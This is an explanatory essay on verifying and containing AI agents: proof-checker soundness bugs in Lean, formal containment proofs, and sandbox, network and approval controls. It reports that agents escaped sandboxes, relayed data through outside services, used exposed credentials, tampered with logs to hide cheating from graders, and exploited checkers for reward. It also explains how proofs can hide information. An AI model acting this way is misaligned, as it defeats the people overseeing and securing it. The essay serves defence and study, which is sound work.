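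A tester can include timing by treating the answer and its arrival time together as the output. The agent in this example would then fail the test. The owner could fix this by having the software hold every answer until five minutes after the request. Runs that take longer would have to end without an answer, or their delay would again leak information. Whether a run meets the deadline could still depend on the payroll file, which is the same leak termination-insensitive noninterference permits. If the answers themselves do not depend on the payroll file, and at most 1% of runs miss the deadline with any version of it, then changing the file can shift the probability of any outcome by at most one percentage point per run.

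## What a symbolic verifier proves and what it leaves open

The owner might hope to avoid labels and repeated runs by having a symbolic verifier check everything the agent produces. She could argue as follows:

1. The verifier accepts only outputs that meet the specification.
2. The specification says what she wants.
3. The checked output is the system's only effect.

It follows that every effect the system has is one she wants, so the model behind the verifier can do no harm. The argument is valid, and none of its premises mentions the model, so it would apply equally to a model that an attacker had hijacked. But each premise needs its own evidence. Showing that the verifier accepts only correct proofs means examining a program, while showing that the specification matches what she wants means examining the specification and finding out what she wants.

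### How Lean's kernel checks a proof

The proof assistant Lean is a good test of the claim that a verifier accepts only what it should, because its designers gave the job of checking proofs to one small program, the kernel. Lean treats a statement as a *type* and a proof as an object of that type. Ordinary programming languages use types to separate kinds of data, such as numbers and text, and reject a program that confuses them. Lean's types can express theorems, so Lean checks a proof by checking that an object has the claimed type.

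People can also define new types. For example, they might define the whole numbers by stating that zero is a whole number and that every whole number has a successor. The kernel generates the rules for reasoning about each new type, which for the whole numbers are the rules of induction. If it generated a rule that allowed too much, someone could use that rule to prove something false.

One false theorem would undermine all the others. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof, and any other statement follows from it. Someone who proved False could then prove both that an invoice total is correct and that it is incorrect.

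### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. According to the conjecture, the procedure always reaches 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance.

The disproof relied on a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, reproduces much of an account by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. When someone nests a new type inside an existing one, the kernel generates a helper type. This step drops some unused arguments, which the kernel had not checked first, so it failed to detect a malformed one in the disproof. Lean's front end, which prepares source code for the kernel, does check these arguments, but the disproof bypassed it.

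On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. The disproof had been public for three days by then, and the bug had existed for longer.

According to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026, someone could exploit the bug even through comparator, the tool used in the strictest procedure in Lean's manual. By default, comparator passes the proof to the same kernel.

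Chris Bailey's nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, did check the malformed argument that Lean's kernel never inspected. A week-old version still accepted the argument, and therefore the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that the current version had already fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code.

### Eight faults in a month

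Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness faults between 22 July and 21 August 2026.

| Fix released | What went wrong | How other checks fared |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel missed a check on the contents of some definitions | Comparator was unaffected |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped an argument, as in the Collatz disproof | Current nanoda lacked the bug, but an older version accepted the disproof, and lean4lean shared the bug |
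| 10 August | Three more faults, in the kernel and the module system | One affected comparator unless the user added an outside checker |
| 21 August | The kernel's answer on whether two expressions were equal could depend on what it had compared earlier | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 21 August | The kernel misclassified a malformed expression instead of rejecting it | nanoda also accepted the false proof, but lean4lean probably lacked the bug |
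| 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted the kernel's memory | nanoda was unaffected |

AI models helped find or exploit at least five of the eight. Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 credits that day's bug to Patrick Hulin, who had help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The release notes of 10 August list three more faults and a possible fourth. Those of 21 August describe the last three in the table, which OpenAI's Daniel Selsam found using the company's internal models, according to Lean's notes of 14 September.

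The equality fault arose from a sensible time-saving shortcut. The kernel's test for equality never wrongly declares two expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise that they are. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The shortcut grouped expressions the kernel had already found equal, so the kernel would accept A and C as equal after the other two comparisons but not before. Accepting them was correct, but other code relied on getting consistent answers. With a carefully constructed input, this inconsistency produced a faulty reasoning rule that made it possible to prove False.

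The developers note that the three faults fixed on 21 August all need deliberately constructed input. They matter for proofs from untrusted sources, but not for mathematicians who check only their own work, so they are weak evidence against theorems that people have proved in Lean. But Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and it now looks much less safe to assume that Lean will reject any such proof of a false theorem.

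It is hard to tell how many faults remain. The developers fixed eight in a month because people and models had started looking hard for them. That search may have found most of them or only the easiest ones. The September release also added defensive checks, including one that rechecks the reasoning rules the kernel generates for a new type.

### What separate checkers add

Comparator relies on Lean's kernel being correct. According to Lean's *Comparator*, if nanoda is also switched on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. Even that weaker assumption was false for anyone who used the old nanoda in late July.

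A false proof still has to pass both kernels. Two unrelated bugs are usually not enough, because a proof that exploits one is unlikely to trigger the other. The Collatz disproof worked only because both kernels accepted the same malformed argument.

An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have stopped three of the four individual faults in the table for which Lean's notes report its results. Both kernels made the same mistake on the fourth, the misclassified expression. Programmers who write a second kernel may learn Lean's rules from the official one, so the two kernels' mistakes are not fully independent.

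Using more kernels also helps because disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. If one kernel rejects a proof that another accepts, the user has a reason to investigate, even without knowing which is right. Lean's slides of June 2026 name four kernels and point to a website where anyone can submit another.

Checkers can verify proofs that are too long for any human referee. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the help of Claude and about 17 million lines of Lean long. The next day, the nonprofit that develops Lean said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. The article adds that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The summer's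 four faults support that claim, but they are a small sample.

### Trusted code outside the kernel

Even a flawless kernel depends on other software. Lean's kernel uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic on very large numbers, and older versions of GMP contain bugs that can make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases. Until August, Lean's official portable Linux releases included one of those versions. An independent kernel that does its own arithmetic would catch such errors.

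The kernel also uses Lean's *runtime*, the code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes a memory error in the runtime in April 2026. Ten AI agents had written a compression program called lean-zip and proved its core correct in Lean. kirancodes removed the proofs so they would not influence the result, then had a Claude agent test the code with almost 106 million malformed or random inputs.

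The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive for a kind of program with a long history of them. They did find one in the Lean runtime, and it affected every version up to that point. When the runtime calculated how much memory a very large request needed, the number could overflow, and the runtime would then set aside far too little. The tests also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which the agents had proved nothing about.

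The April error put ordinary Lean programs at risk. The August counter fault, also in the runtime, showed that corrupted memory could make the kernel itself accept a proof of False.

Some proofs depend on even more code. In *native evaluation*, Lean compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the answer, instead of having the kernel work through each step. This is faster, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with any hand-written code that replaces a function's logical definition. If the compiled function behaves differently from the definition, someone can prove a false statement.

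Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that exploits a function for cutting up text. Lean's September notes describe how that function's compiled behaviour differed from its logical definition. Trail of Bits emphasises that the kernel was not at fault, but the editor still displayed the check marks that users take as a sign of a correct proof. Lean records native evaluation as an extra axiom, so a careful reader can see whether a proof depends on it. Outside checkers can't verify a proof that does, because they lack the compiler.

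### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

A bug-free kernel would still accept a correct proof of a statement nobody intended. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign for whole numbers to mean multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is correct because 1 times 0 is 0. Lean's usual checks accept it, and Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

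Comparator guards against this trick. The user writes the theorem in a separate file that the prover can't change, and comparator rejects any proof whose statement differs in meaning from the user's. But the user's statement can also be wrong.

- *The statement may be false.* Sweeney, Rothgang and colleagues (2025) discussed an alleged Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture, and one participant noticed that its author had forgotten to exclude zero. Half of zero is zero, so the procedure never reaches 1 from there, and no correct proof of that statement could exist.
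- *The statement may be empty.* Rute (2025) warns of contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem. Anything is true of every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3, because there are no such numbers.
- *The statement may allow a useless answer.* Comparator's documentation imagines asking a prover to fill in whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true or false. The prover could fill in "the Riemann Hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is true exactly when the hypothesis is true.

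Lean's developers advise that a second verifier, possibly a person, should always check answers of the last kind.

Good specifications can also leave things out. One of the main theorems about lean-zip is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for data smaller than a gigabyte. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy this theorem without saving any space. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged archives, because it applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed itself.

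A proof that the total equals the sum of the twelve invoice amounts would still be correct if one supplier had since issued a credit note, but the owner would overpay. She could add credit notes to the specification only if she thought of them.

Such gaps matter more when developers train a model against the checker, because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts. In 2025, a prover model from DeepSeek used an ordinary proof command in a way that made Lean skip a theorem instead of checking it. One participant in Rute's discussion argued that a model that explored enough was likely to find any flaw in a checker and would then use it to get more reward. Bailey had pointed out earlier that the most thorough checks are too slow for a training loop. He also found it unclear whether the flaw had made DeepSeek's model worse or only inflated its reported results. If developers use faster,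 weaker checks during training, a model may learn tricks that only a later, stricter check would catch.

### Where an accepted answer came from

A model searching for a proof may run programs, read a library of theorems or look things up online, and each of these can have effects beyond the proof itself. For example, a web search sends information outside the system, and building a Lean file can run arbitrary code. A verifier that checks only the finished proof can't rule out such effects.

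A proof also doesn't reliably show where it came from. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that his disproof got past nanoda through a bug that had become public only days earlier, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the bug report. The disproof's text would be the same either way, so studying it wouldn't settle the question. Layzell's evolved radio circuits raised the same problem, because the score for an output did not depend on how a circuit had produced it.

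Comparator builds a submitted proof in a sandbox that lets the proof's code read the whole file system but write to only a few places. This is reasonable for a tool meant to stop a proof from tampering with its own check, but if the owner ran a stranger's proof through comparator on her laptop, the proof's code could read her payroll file.

A correct proof is correct no matter who wrote it or what they read first, so a mathematician could reply that it doesn't matter whether a model stayed within its intended inputs. This is right as far as the truth of the theorem is concerned. If a model had copied its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from a forgotten notebook, the hypothesis would still be true.

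A correct result is not enough when the task is a test or the data is private. If an exam is meant to measure whether a model can find proofs, a model that downloads a valid proof has spoiled the measurement. Lean's developers built comparator with advice from the organisers of a mathematics competition for AI systems, where the difference between finding a proof and downloading one matters. Similarly, an employee's objection to having her salary read doesn't depend on whether the total was correct.

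A strict specification still limits what outside data can do. Only one invoice total is correct, so if nothing else leaves the system, the payroll file can't change an accepted total. It can only affect whether an answer arrives, which is the leak that termination-insensitive noninterference permits.

Proofs can carry more hidden information, because a theorem usually has many correct proofs. If a proof has seven places where either of two steps would work, the model can choose among $2^7 = 128$ versions, enough to encode one of the 128 salary bands from the earlier example. A proof of 17 million lines could encode far more. The owner could prevent this by having the verifier report only whether it accepted the proof, and then deleting the proof. Each verdict could still carry one bit, since the model might deliberately submit an invalid proof.

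### Proving the boundary

Another strategy is to prove that the software carrying out the model's requests allows only permitted effects. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this while assuming that the model may choose any action available to it. Unlike 300 clean test runs, the proof covers every possible sequence of actions.

They describe the software as a machine that moves between states. In state $s$, the model chooses an action $a$, the software produces an event $e$, and the state becomes $s'$. Events are the effects at the boundary, such as reading a file. The policy is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ that holds for every permitted step. The theorem concludes that

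$$\Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) \quad \text{for every step } i \text{ and every sequence of actions } a_0, a_1, \ldots$$

For the invoices, the policy might allow the software to read only files inside the invoice folder. If the model requested the payroll file, the software would have to produce an event with no effect. The policy would then hold, because the software had read nothing outside the folder.

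The theorem rests on two further proofs. The first shows that a simplified description of the software obeys the policy whatever the model does. The second shows that the detailed description matches the simplified one. For this, the two descriptions must start in matching states, and every step of the detailed one must have a matching step in the simplified one with the same action. The detailed step must also be permitted whenever the simplified step is. By induction, the guarantee then holds for a run of any length.

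Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, through an interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only under one folder, call only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which checked each part of the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny has no small kernel like Lean's, so its whole verifier must be trusted, as must its compiler.

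### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about a mathematical description of the software. Applying it to a running agent requires *effect exclusivity*, the assumption that every effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney list what this assumption excludes, including direct calls to other code, file or network access that bypasses the interface, and faults in the operating system or hardware. They recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox, which would limit the damage if the assumption failed.

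The four ways outside data can reach an agent test this assumption differently.

If the owner grants access too widely, the proof doesn't correct her mistake. It guarantees that the agent reads only files under the permitted folder, so it protects a payroll file stored elsewhere but not one she has left inside. The protection also depends on how the policy defines a folder. If the policy checks only the text of a file's path, a shortcut in the invoice folder could lead to the payroll file. The recorded event would look permitted even though the computer had opened a file outside the folder.

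A path that the owner overlooked, such as the forgotten currency converter, is blocked if the agent can reach it only as a tool in the verified interface, because that tool isn't on the list. If the agent can reach it another way, effect exclusivity is false and the theorem doesn't apply. A listed tool can also do more than its name suggests. A policy that permitted package installation would have allowed requests to OpenAI's package service, but the proof would not have covered what the service did with them. Moon and Varshney warn that if the interface includes a general command shell, the guarantee only limits the agent to whatever the shell can do.

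The theorem mostly doesn't cover physical signals. The policy can block calls to a microphone tool, but the description of the software leaves out timing, side channels and hardware behaviour.

The theorem does not protect against inference from permitted data. For example, an agent can work out the wage bill from the payroll bureau's invoice, which it is permitted to read. The policy also can't express noninterference, because it applies to one step at a time and noninterference is defined by comparing runs.

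### Specifications written by a model

Someone also has to write the policy and the proofs. Moon and Varshney automated much of this with Claude models, which creates a risk of trivially true specifications. To guard against this, they had the model write each safety property without access to the code it was meant to constrain. They also tested whether Dafny rejected versions whose proofs had been emptied or deliberately made faulty.

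In a comparison where the model could see the code, one failure got past every test. The property template did not fit the program, so the model left one field of the description empty. The policy required every entry in that field to be permitted, which was true because there were no entries. Dafny accepted the result, even though nothing monitored the effect the field was supposed to record.

The evidence comes from four runs on two small programs, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. But a successful Dafny check was not enough to show that the specification covered the intended effects. The researchers propose an additional test for properties that hold only because nothing is recorded.

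### Does the guarantee survive more capable models?

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because it depends only on whether the software matches its specification. This is true of the theorem, which covers every action a model could choose.

As models improve, the assumptions behind the theorem can become less likely to hold, even though the theorem remains true. One of them, effect exclusivity, fails if a model finds a usable flaw below the verified interface, and better models are better at finding flaws. The faults found in Lean over the summer are direct evidence of this, since models helped to find them in a program that experts had designed to be small and trustworthy.

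An agent limited to four kinds of action has fewer ways to reach a flaw in the operating system than one that can run any command. But a separate parser has to extract each action from the model's text before the verified code receives it. The proof assumes that this parser is correct, although the parser's input comes directly from the model.

### seL4 and information flow

In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues published a more demanding proof about seL4, a small operating-system kernel designed for security. They proved that its 8,830 lines of C code enforce a form of noninterference, in which information can pass between parts of a system only along routes that a policy permits.

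To use this for the invoices, the owner would put the agent and the payroll file in separate partitions and permit no route from the payroll partition to the agent's. The theorem would then guarantee that the payroll file can't influence the agent through the parts of the system that the theorem covers. If she wanted the agent to know whether the bureau's fee was correct, she could permit one route through a small checking program. She would have to trust that program, because the theorem covers which partitions can communicate but not what a permitted program sends.

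The proof covers more of the paths an owner might overlook than Containment Verification does. Every program in the agent's partition must go through the kernel to reach another partition, so a forgotten currency converter would be under the same restrictions as the model. The proof can't correct a policy that allows too much or prevent inference from permitted data.

In their proof, Murray and colleagues assumed that the compiler, hand-written assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. The kernel gives each partition fixed time slots, so one partition's workload can't change when another is scheduled to run. But partitions can still affect one another's speed through shared hardware such as the processor's cache, and the proof does not cover these timing channels. Moon and Varshney compare their exclusion of hardware behaviour with the one in seL4's original correctness proof.

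### Guaranteed safe AI

Both proofs deal with what happens inside a computer, but people often care about consequences outside it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to cover these too. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world.
- A *safety specification* defines which of those effects are acceptable.
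- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose the invoice agent can also make payments. Containment Verification could guarantee that the agent pays only accounts on an approved list. A guarantee that it never pays a fraudster would need a world model that describes how dishonest suppliers get onto the list. If that model left out a common kind of fraud, the firm could lose money even if the proof were correct.

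Verification has advanced most since 2024, because models can now find long formal proofs. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that several start-ups and AI laboratories want to use this ability to verify ordinary software. Clark Barrett, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, co-founded one start-up and is its co-chief executive. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, and these companies hope to do it in hours or days.

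Specifications are still a bottleneck because, as Metz notes, someone has to define how a program should behave before an AI system can prove that it does. Moon and Varshney automated part of that work, but their empty field shows that automated specifications need checking too.

World models need the most work. Containment Verification needs only a description of events at the software's boundary, and the start-ups have chosen software partly because programmers can define much of its behaviour exactly. Predicting what an agent can sense in an office is much harder. A world model of the owner's phone would have to include every part that can pick up speech, even the gyroscope. If the model included only the microphone, a verifier could produce a valid proof that the agent had no access to sound while the agent transcribed her calls from the gyroscope.

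## Limiting a system's reach in practice

Nobody can describe everything an agent might sense in an office, so the owner of the invoices can run her agent in an environment small enough to describe. The payroll file, the microphone and the open internet connection can stay on her laptop, outside that environment.

### An environment for twelve invoices

She begins by listing what the task needs: twelve files, a language model, an exchange rate for the invoice in euros, and a way to output the total. The list takes time to write, but it lets her provide things the agent might otherwise try to get in ways she doesn't want. She can also shorten the list by looking up the euro rate herself and saving it in a text file, so that the agent no longer needs the web. The rate will be a few hours old, which hardly matters for one bill.

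The list may even show that she doesn't need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, advises organisations to consider simpler ways of handling repetitive tasks. If her suppliers sent their amounts in a spreadsheet, a formula could add them up.

Next, she denies access to everything that isn't on the list. If she allowed everything except the payroll file, the agent could read any other sensitive file she forgot to block. When she denies access by default, if she forgets to list a file the agent needs, the agent can't finish and she finds out about her mistake. A few runs will fail before the list is right.

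She then copies the thirteen files into the environment. If she mounted the folder instead, the agent would have access to everything in it, including anything she or another program saved there later. Because she copies the files before the run starts, she knows afterwards exactly which ones the agent had. But the agent won't see a corrected invoice that arrives an hour later. She also has to check that each item is an ordinary file, because copying a shortcut can copy the file it points to.

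The run needs one credential, a key for the company that hosts the model. She issues a key for this run alone, with a one-hour expiry and a small spending limit. If the key leaked, it would probably expire before anyone found it, unlike the credentials that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face. But a short-lived key can expire in the middle of a long run, and whatever issues the keys becomes part of the trusted base.

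Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests having a proxy outside the environment add the key to each approved request. The agent can then use the key without holding it, so it can't copy the key or give it to another agent.

She runs the agent in a virtual machine, so that a flaw in the agent's kernel doesn't expose the laptop. The virtual machine takes memory and start-up time. For a rough idea of the overhead isolation can add, Rashidi points to a system that separates an agent's third-party components from one another, which added less than 30% on most test queries.

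The network rules belong outside the virtual machine. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had already gained full control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox. The agent could presumably have rewritten any firewall inside that machine.

The owner's rules allow the agent to contact only the model host, and only to send a context and receive a response. The rules restrict the kind of request because an approved site can pass data on. During the July breach, agents used a website-screenshot service as a relay and read the results from the pictures it returned. If the model host offers web searches that run on its own servers, the proxy also has to refuse requests that switch them on. These rules stop the agent from installing software during the run, so any program for reading scanned invoices has to be installed by the owner before the run starts.

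The environment shares no writable service with any other run, which rules out message boards like the one in OpenAI's package service. This is easy for her because she runs only one agent a month. A laboratory with thousands of runs would have to store many separate copies of software, or give every run the same read-only disk with the software already installed.

A virtual machine has no microphone or camera unless its settings connect one, so the user leaves both disconnected. She then has to type her requests and scan any paper invoices herself. The machine keeps its clock because too much software depends on it, so some timing channels remain.

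The logs stay on the proxy and the laptop, where the agent can't alter them. OpenAI found that models in the July evaluations sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the grader. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors used. The owner also has to protect her logs, since they contain the invoices. Somebody has to read the logs too, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs can be large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find what matters.

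When the run ends, a small program on the laptop accepts twelve amounts and a total, checks the addition and rejects anything else. She saves the logs and deletes the virtual machine, so nothing left in it can reach a later run. Deleting it also discards any useful preparation the agent did, and doesn't remove anything the model host has kept. If something went wrong, she should freeze the machine instead, because deleting it would destroy evidence. OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package service for this or a similar reason.

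In this environment, the agent can still work out the wage bill from the payroll bureau's invoice, and a dishonest supplier can still mislead it about an amount. But the agent has no payroll file to read and can't contact anyone except the model host.

### Why layers must fail separately

Two controls that each fail 1% of the time will fail together 0.01% of the time, but only if their failures are unrelated. In general,

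$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails})$$

Suppose the owner uses one management program to set up both the virtual machine and the proxy. In a share $c$ of runs, a fault in that program disables both. In the other runs, each control fails independently with probability $p$. If $c$ and $p$ are both 0.5%, each control still fails about 1% of the time, so testing them one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. But the chance that both fail is

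$$c + (1-c)p^2 \approx 0.5\%$$

That is about 50 times the 0.01% she was counting on. A third control set up by the same program would hardly help, because all three would fail whenever the program did.

OpenAI's package service was connected to all the runs and to the internet, so its flaws made both the containers and the network rules ineffective.

Controls that fail independently aren't enough if an agent can keep its progress between attempts. OpenAI argues that when an organisation uses several independent controls, a group of agents has to get past all of them simultaneously. Suppose each attempt on a control has an independent 1% chance of success. An agent that had to beat two controls in the same attempt would need 10,000 attempts on average. If it could beat the first, keep that access and then work on the second, it would need about 100 for each, or 200 in total. The July agents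 kept their progress by storing discoveries where other agents could find them.

Deleting the environment after each run makes the next agent start from scratch. An alarm on the first control also helps, because it may let someone stop the agent before it gets past the second.

### What official guidance recommends

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. It wrote the guidance with the Australian directorate, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC issued its own interim advice on 20 August, prompted by the year's incidents. OpenAI described its repairs the same month.

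| Control | Joint guidance, May 2026 | NCSC interim advice, August 2026 | OpenAI's changes after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Human approval where an error would be costly, including for egress | No access by default, with a list of approved connections | Few approved destinations, and no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work except through a cache |
| Isolation | Separate domains for high-risk agents | A scale from no isolation to dedicated hardware | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code |
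| Credentials | Expiry when the job is complete | Shortest workable lifetime, with a separate identity for each agent | No shared package-service credential for new runs |
| Logs | No write access for agents | Unalterable where possible | Common monitoring across research systems, with extra sensors on host machines |
| Stopping | Automatic alerts or pauses for unusual behaviour | Immediate halt, including network and model connections | A pause unless staff can rule out a problem within 30 minutes |

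The three agree on least privilege, overlapping controls and human oversight, but differ most in how much risk they would let an agent take. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Following that advice, the owner might let an agent total her invoices but shouldn't let it check the payroll bureau's fee against actual wages.

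The NCSC co-wrote that guidance, but its August advice also covers riskier work. Turner reports that, for particularly high-risk activities, the NCSC considers the most robust approach to be a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. The strictest of its four levels of network restriction has no external access and a model that runs locally. The owner's invoices would then stay in the building, but she would need a computer that could run a good enough model.

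Press accounts differ on when the NCSC recommends sandboxes. Turner reports that agents should always run in one, while Infosecurity Magazine links the advice to higher-risk deployments. Both report that organisations shouldn't rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. Turner adds that riskier uses may need more safeguards, such as deterministic provers, which would include symbolic verifiers.

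Neither document is binding. The joint guidance says it is general material and not legal advice, and the NCSC intends to replace its interim advice with formal guidance. A firm that exposes its employees' pay can break data-protection law even if it followed either document.

The joint guidance also refers readers to two other bodies. One is NIST, the US standards institute, which publishes a design called *zero trust*, in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the network. In the May guidance, the agencies apply this design by recommending that an agent's identity and permissions be checked at each request. They explain that a permission checked only at start-up can stay in force after it should have ended.

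OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, includes "excessive agency" in its list for applications built on language models. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's material for working out what could go wrong, but caution that OWASP's 2025 list concentrates on language models and may miss attacks that only agents make possible. They also refer readers to a newer OWASP list written for agents.

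Specialists seem to regard agents' permissions as an unsolved problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. The participants ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities, and formal verification of security properties ninth.

### What OpenAI changed

In its new design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over a workload, a service or even a whole computer. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine behind two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of computers. Separate firewalls are meant to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

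This addresses the July failure more directly than repairing the package service did, because it also limits what a compromised service can reach. The exception for a cache may be the weakest part. Before the incident, OpenAI ran a service called WebCache that gave some runs controlled access to internet content. On 26 May, agents used it to set up a relay on Hugging Face with credentials that other people had exposed. A cache that returns only stored pages would be much safer than one that forwards live requests. OpenAI allows live fetching only for other research work, case by case.

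Nearly all the evidence for these changes comes from OpenAI. Some of the changes, including the tools for halting evaluations and for continuous testing, were still under way when OpenAI described them in August.

### When a person has to approve

The owner could skip most of this work by having the agent get her approval before each action, but this protects her only if she considers each request carefully.

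In a busier office, agents might make 200 requests a day, of which one in 2,000 is harmful. Reading each request for 30 seconds takes 100 minutes a day, while glancing at each for five seconds takes about 17. A harmful request arrives about once every ten days. On the days in between, a person who approves everything makes no mistakes, so she comes to believe that glancing is enough.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is required. They give no figures for how often reviewers catch harmful requests. Without such figures, an organisation can't know how often approval will fail to stop one.

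The incidents provide some evidence about human judgement. OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after the June alert, whereas AISI's security team contained its incident within about an hour. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* reports the view that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers for more capable agents. But AISI's staff were investigating an unusual event, which is a different task from approving a long series of routine requests.

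Rashidi describes YoloFS, a file system designed to address the same problem. Its designers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. YoloFS instead holds an agent's changes in a staging area, where the user can inspect or undo them. One review at the end could then replace dozens of interruptions. This works for changes to files, but if an agent has read the payroll file or sent it to someone, the user can't undo that.

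Another model can do the first round of review. In the Codex auto-review mode, a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. OpenAI says that in preliminary tests on runs from the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The company gives no false-alarm rate with this result, and in ordinary use that rate largely determines whether people keep paying attention to its warnings.

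Suppose a reviewing model catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Over ten days in the busy office, it would raise about 40 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones. Only about 2% of its alarms would be correct, so a person who saw them all could get used to dismissing them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. But if the agents run on the same model, an invoice that misleads one may mislead them all, so three approvals could be little more reliable than one.

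Approval also fails if the software doesn't wait for it. Rashidi reports two flaws in Claude Code, both since patched, in the step where a user decides whether to trust a project. One could let the project's code run before the user accepted. The other could let a malicious project send out data, including access keys, before the user confirmed.

Approvals are most useful when they are few. In the invoice environment, the agent doesn't need to ask permission for anything during the run. The owner makes one decision at the end, whether to pay, so she can spend several minutes on it.

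### What tight limits cost

One objection is that an agent with so little access can't do much. Results from the information-flow systems support this. With its checks on, FIDES completed little more than half as many banking tasks as an undefended agent. Limits can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In several of the year's incidents, agents looked for another route when one was blocked.

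A system loses less usefulness when its limits can change during a run. Santos-Grueiro found that a fixed, narrow set of permissions kept coding agents from doing legitimate work that crossed from one part of a project into another. Granting extra permissions temporarily made that work possible again, and the agents carried out no forbidden actions in the runs he evaluated.

Showing the agent fewer options may also help by reducing wasted requests. In a small comparison over four episodes, Santos-Grueiro kept the rules the same but showed the model actions it wasn't allowed to take. Blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84, though no forbidden action went through in either case.

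Agents with wide access also do things nobody requested. One of the studies in Rashidi's survey found harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. None of the access-control papers he reviewed tests whether its rules would prevent such actions. Some of these actions may be helpful, and the usual measures of safety and task success don't count the benefit lost by blocking them all.

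For the owner, the main drawback is probably the time setup takes. If setting up the environment takes six hours and adding twelve invoices by hand takes 20 minutes, she needs at least 18 runs to recover the time, or a year and a half at one run a month. With so few invoices, she may be better off using a calculator. A firm that processes invoices for thousands of customers could build the environment once and use it for all of them.

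She can also widen the limits gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with restricted access and expanding it as evaluations justify. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are watching, before allowing agents to work overnight or at weekends.

### Testing the boundary

An environment whose design looks correct can still have an open connection that nobody noticed, as Anthropic's did. The owner can test hers by running an ordinary script inside the virtual machine that tries to do what the agent shouldn't be able to do: open a file on the laptop, contact an unapproved website, change an old log entry and record sound. Every attempt should fail. The script should also make one permitted request to the model and confirm that it succeeds, because a machine with no working connection would pass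 the network tests too.

These tests cover only the routes she has thought of. In OpenAI's timeline, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service failed on 6 July. About 35 hours later, agents reached an outside website.

Decoys can reveal escape routes that nobody anticipated. The owner could leave a fake payroll file on the laptop, outside the virtual machine, and set an alarm to go off when any program opens it. If the alarm goes off during a run, the agent may have broken out. She would have to exclude her backup program, which opens every file, and check that she hadn't opened the decoy herself.

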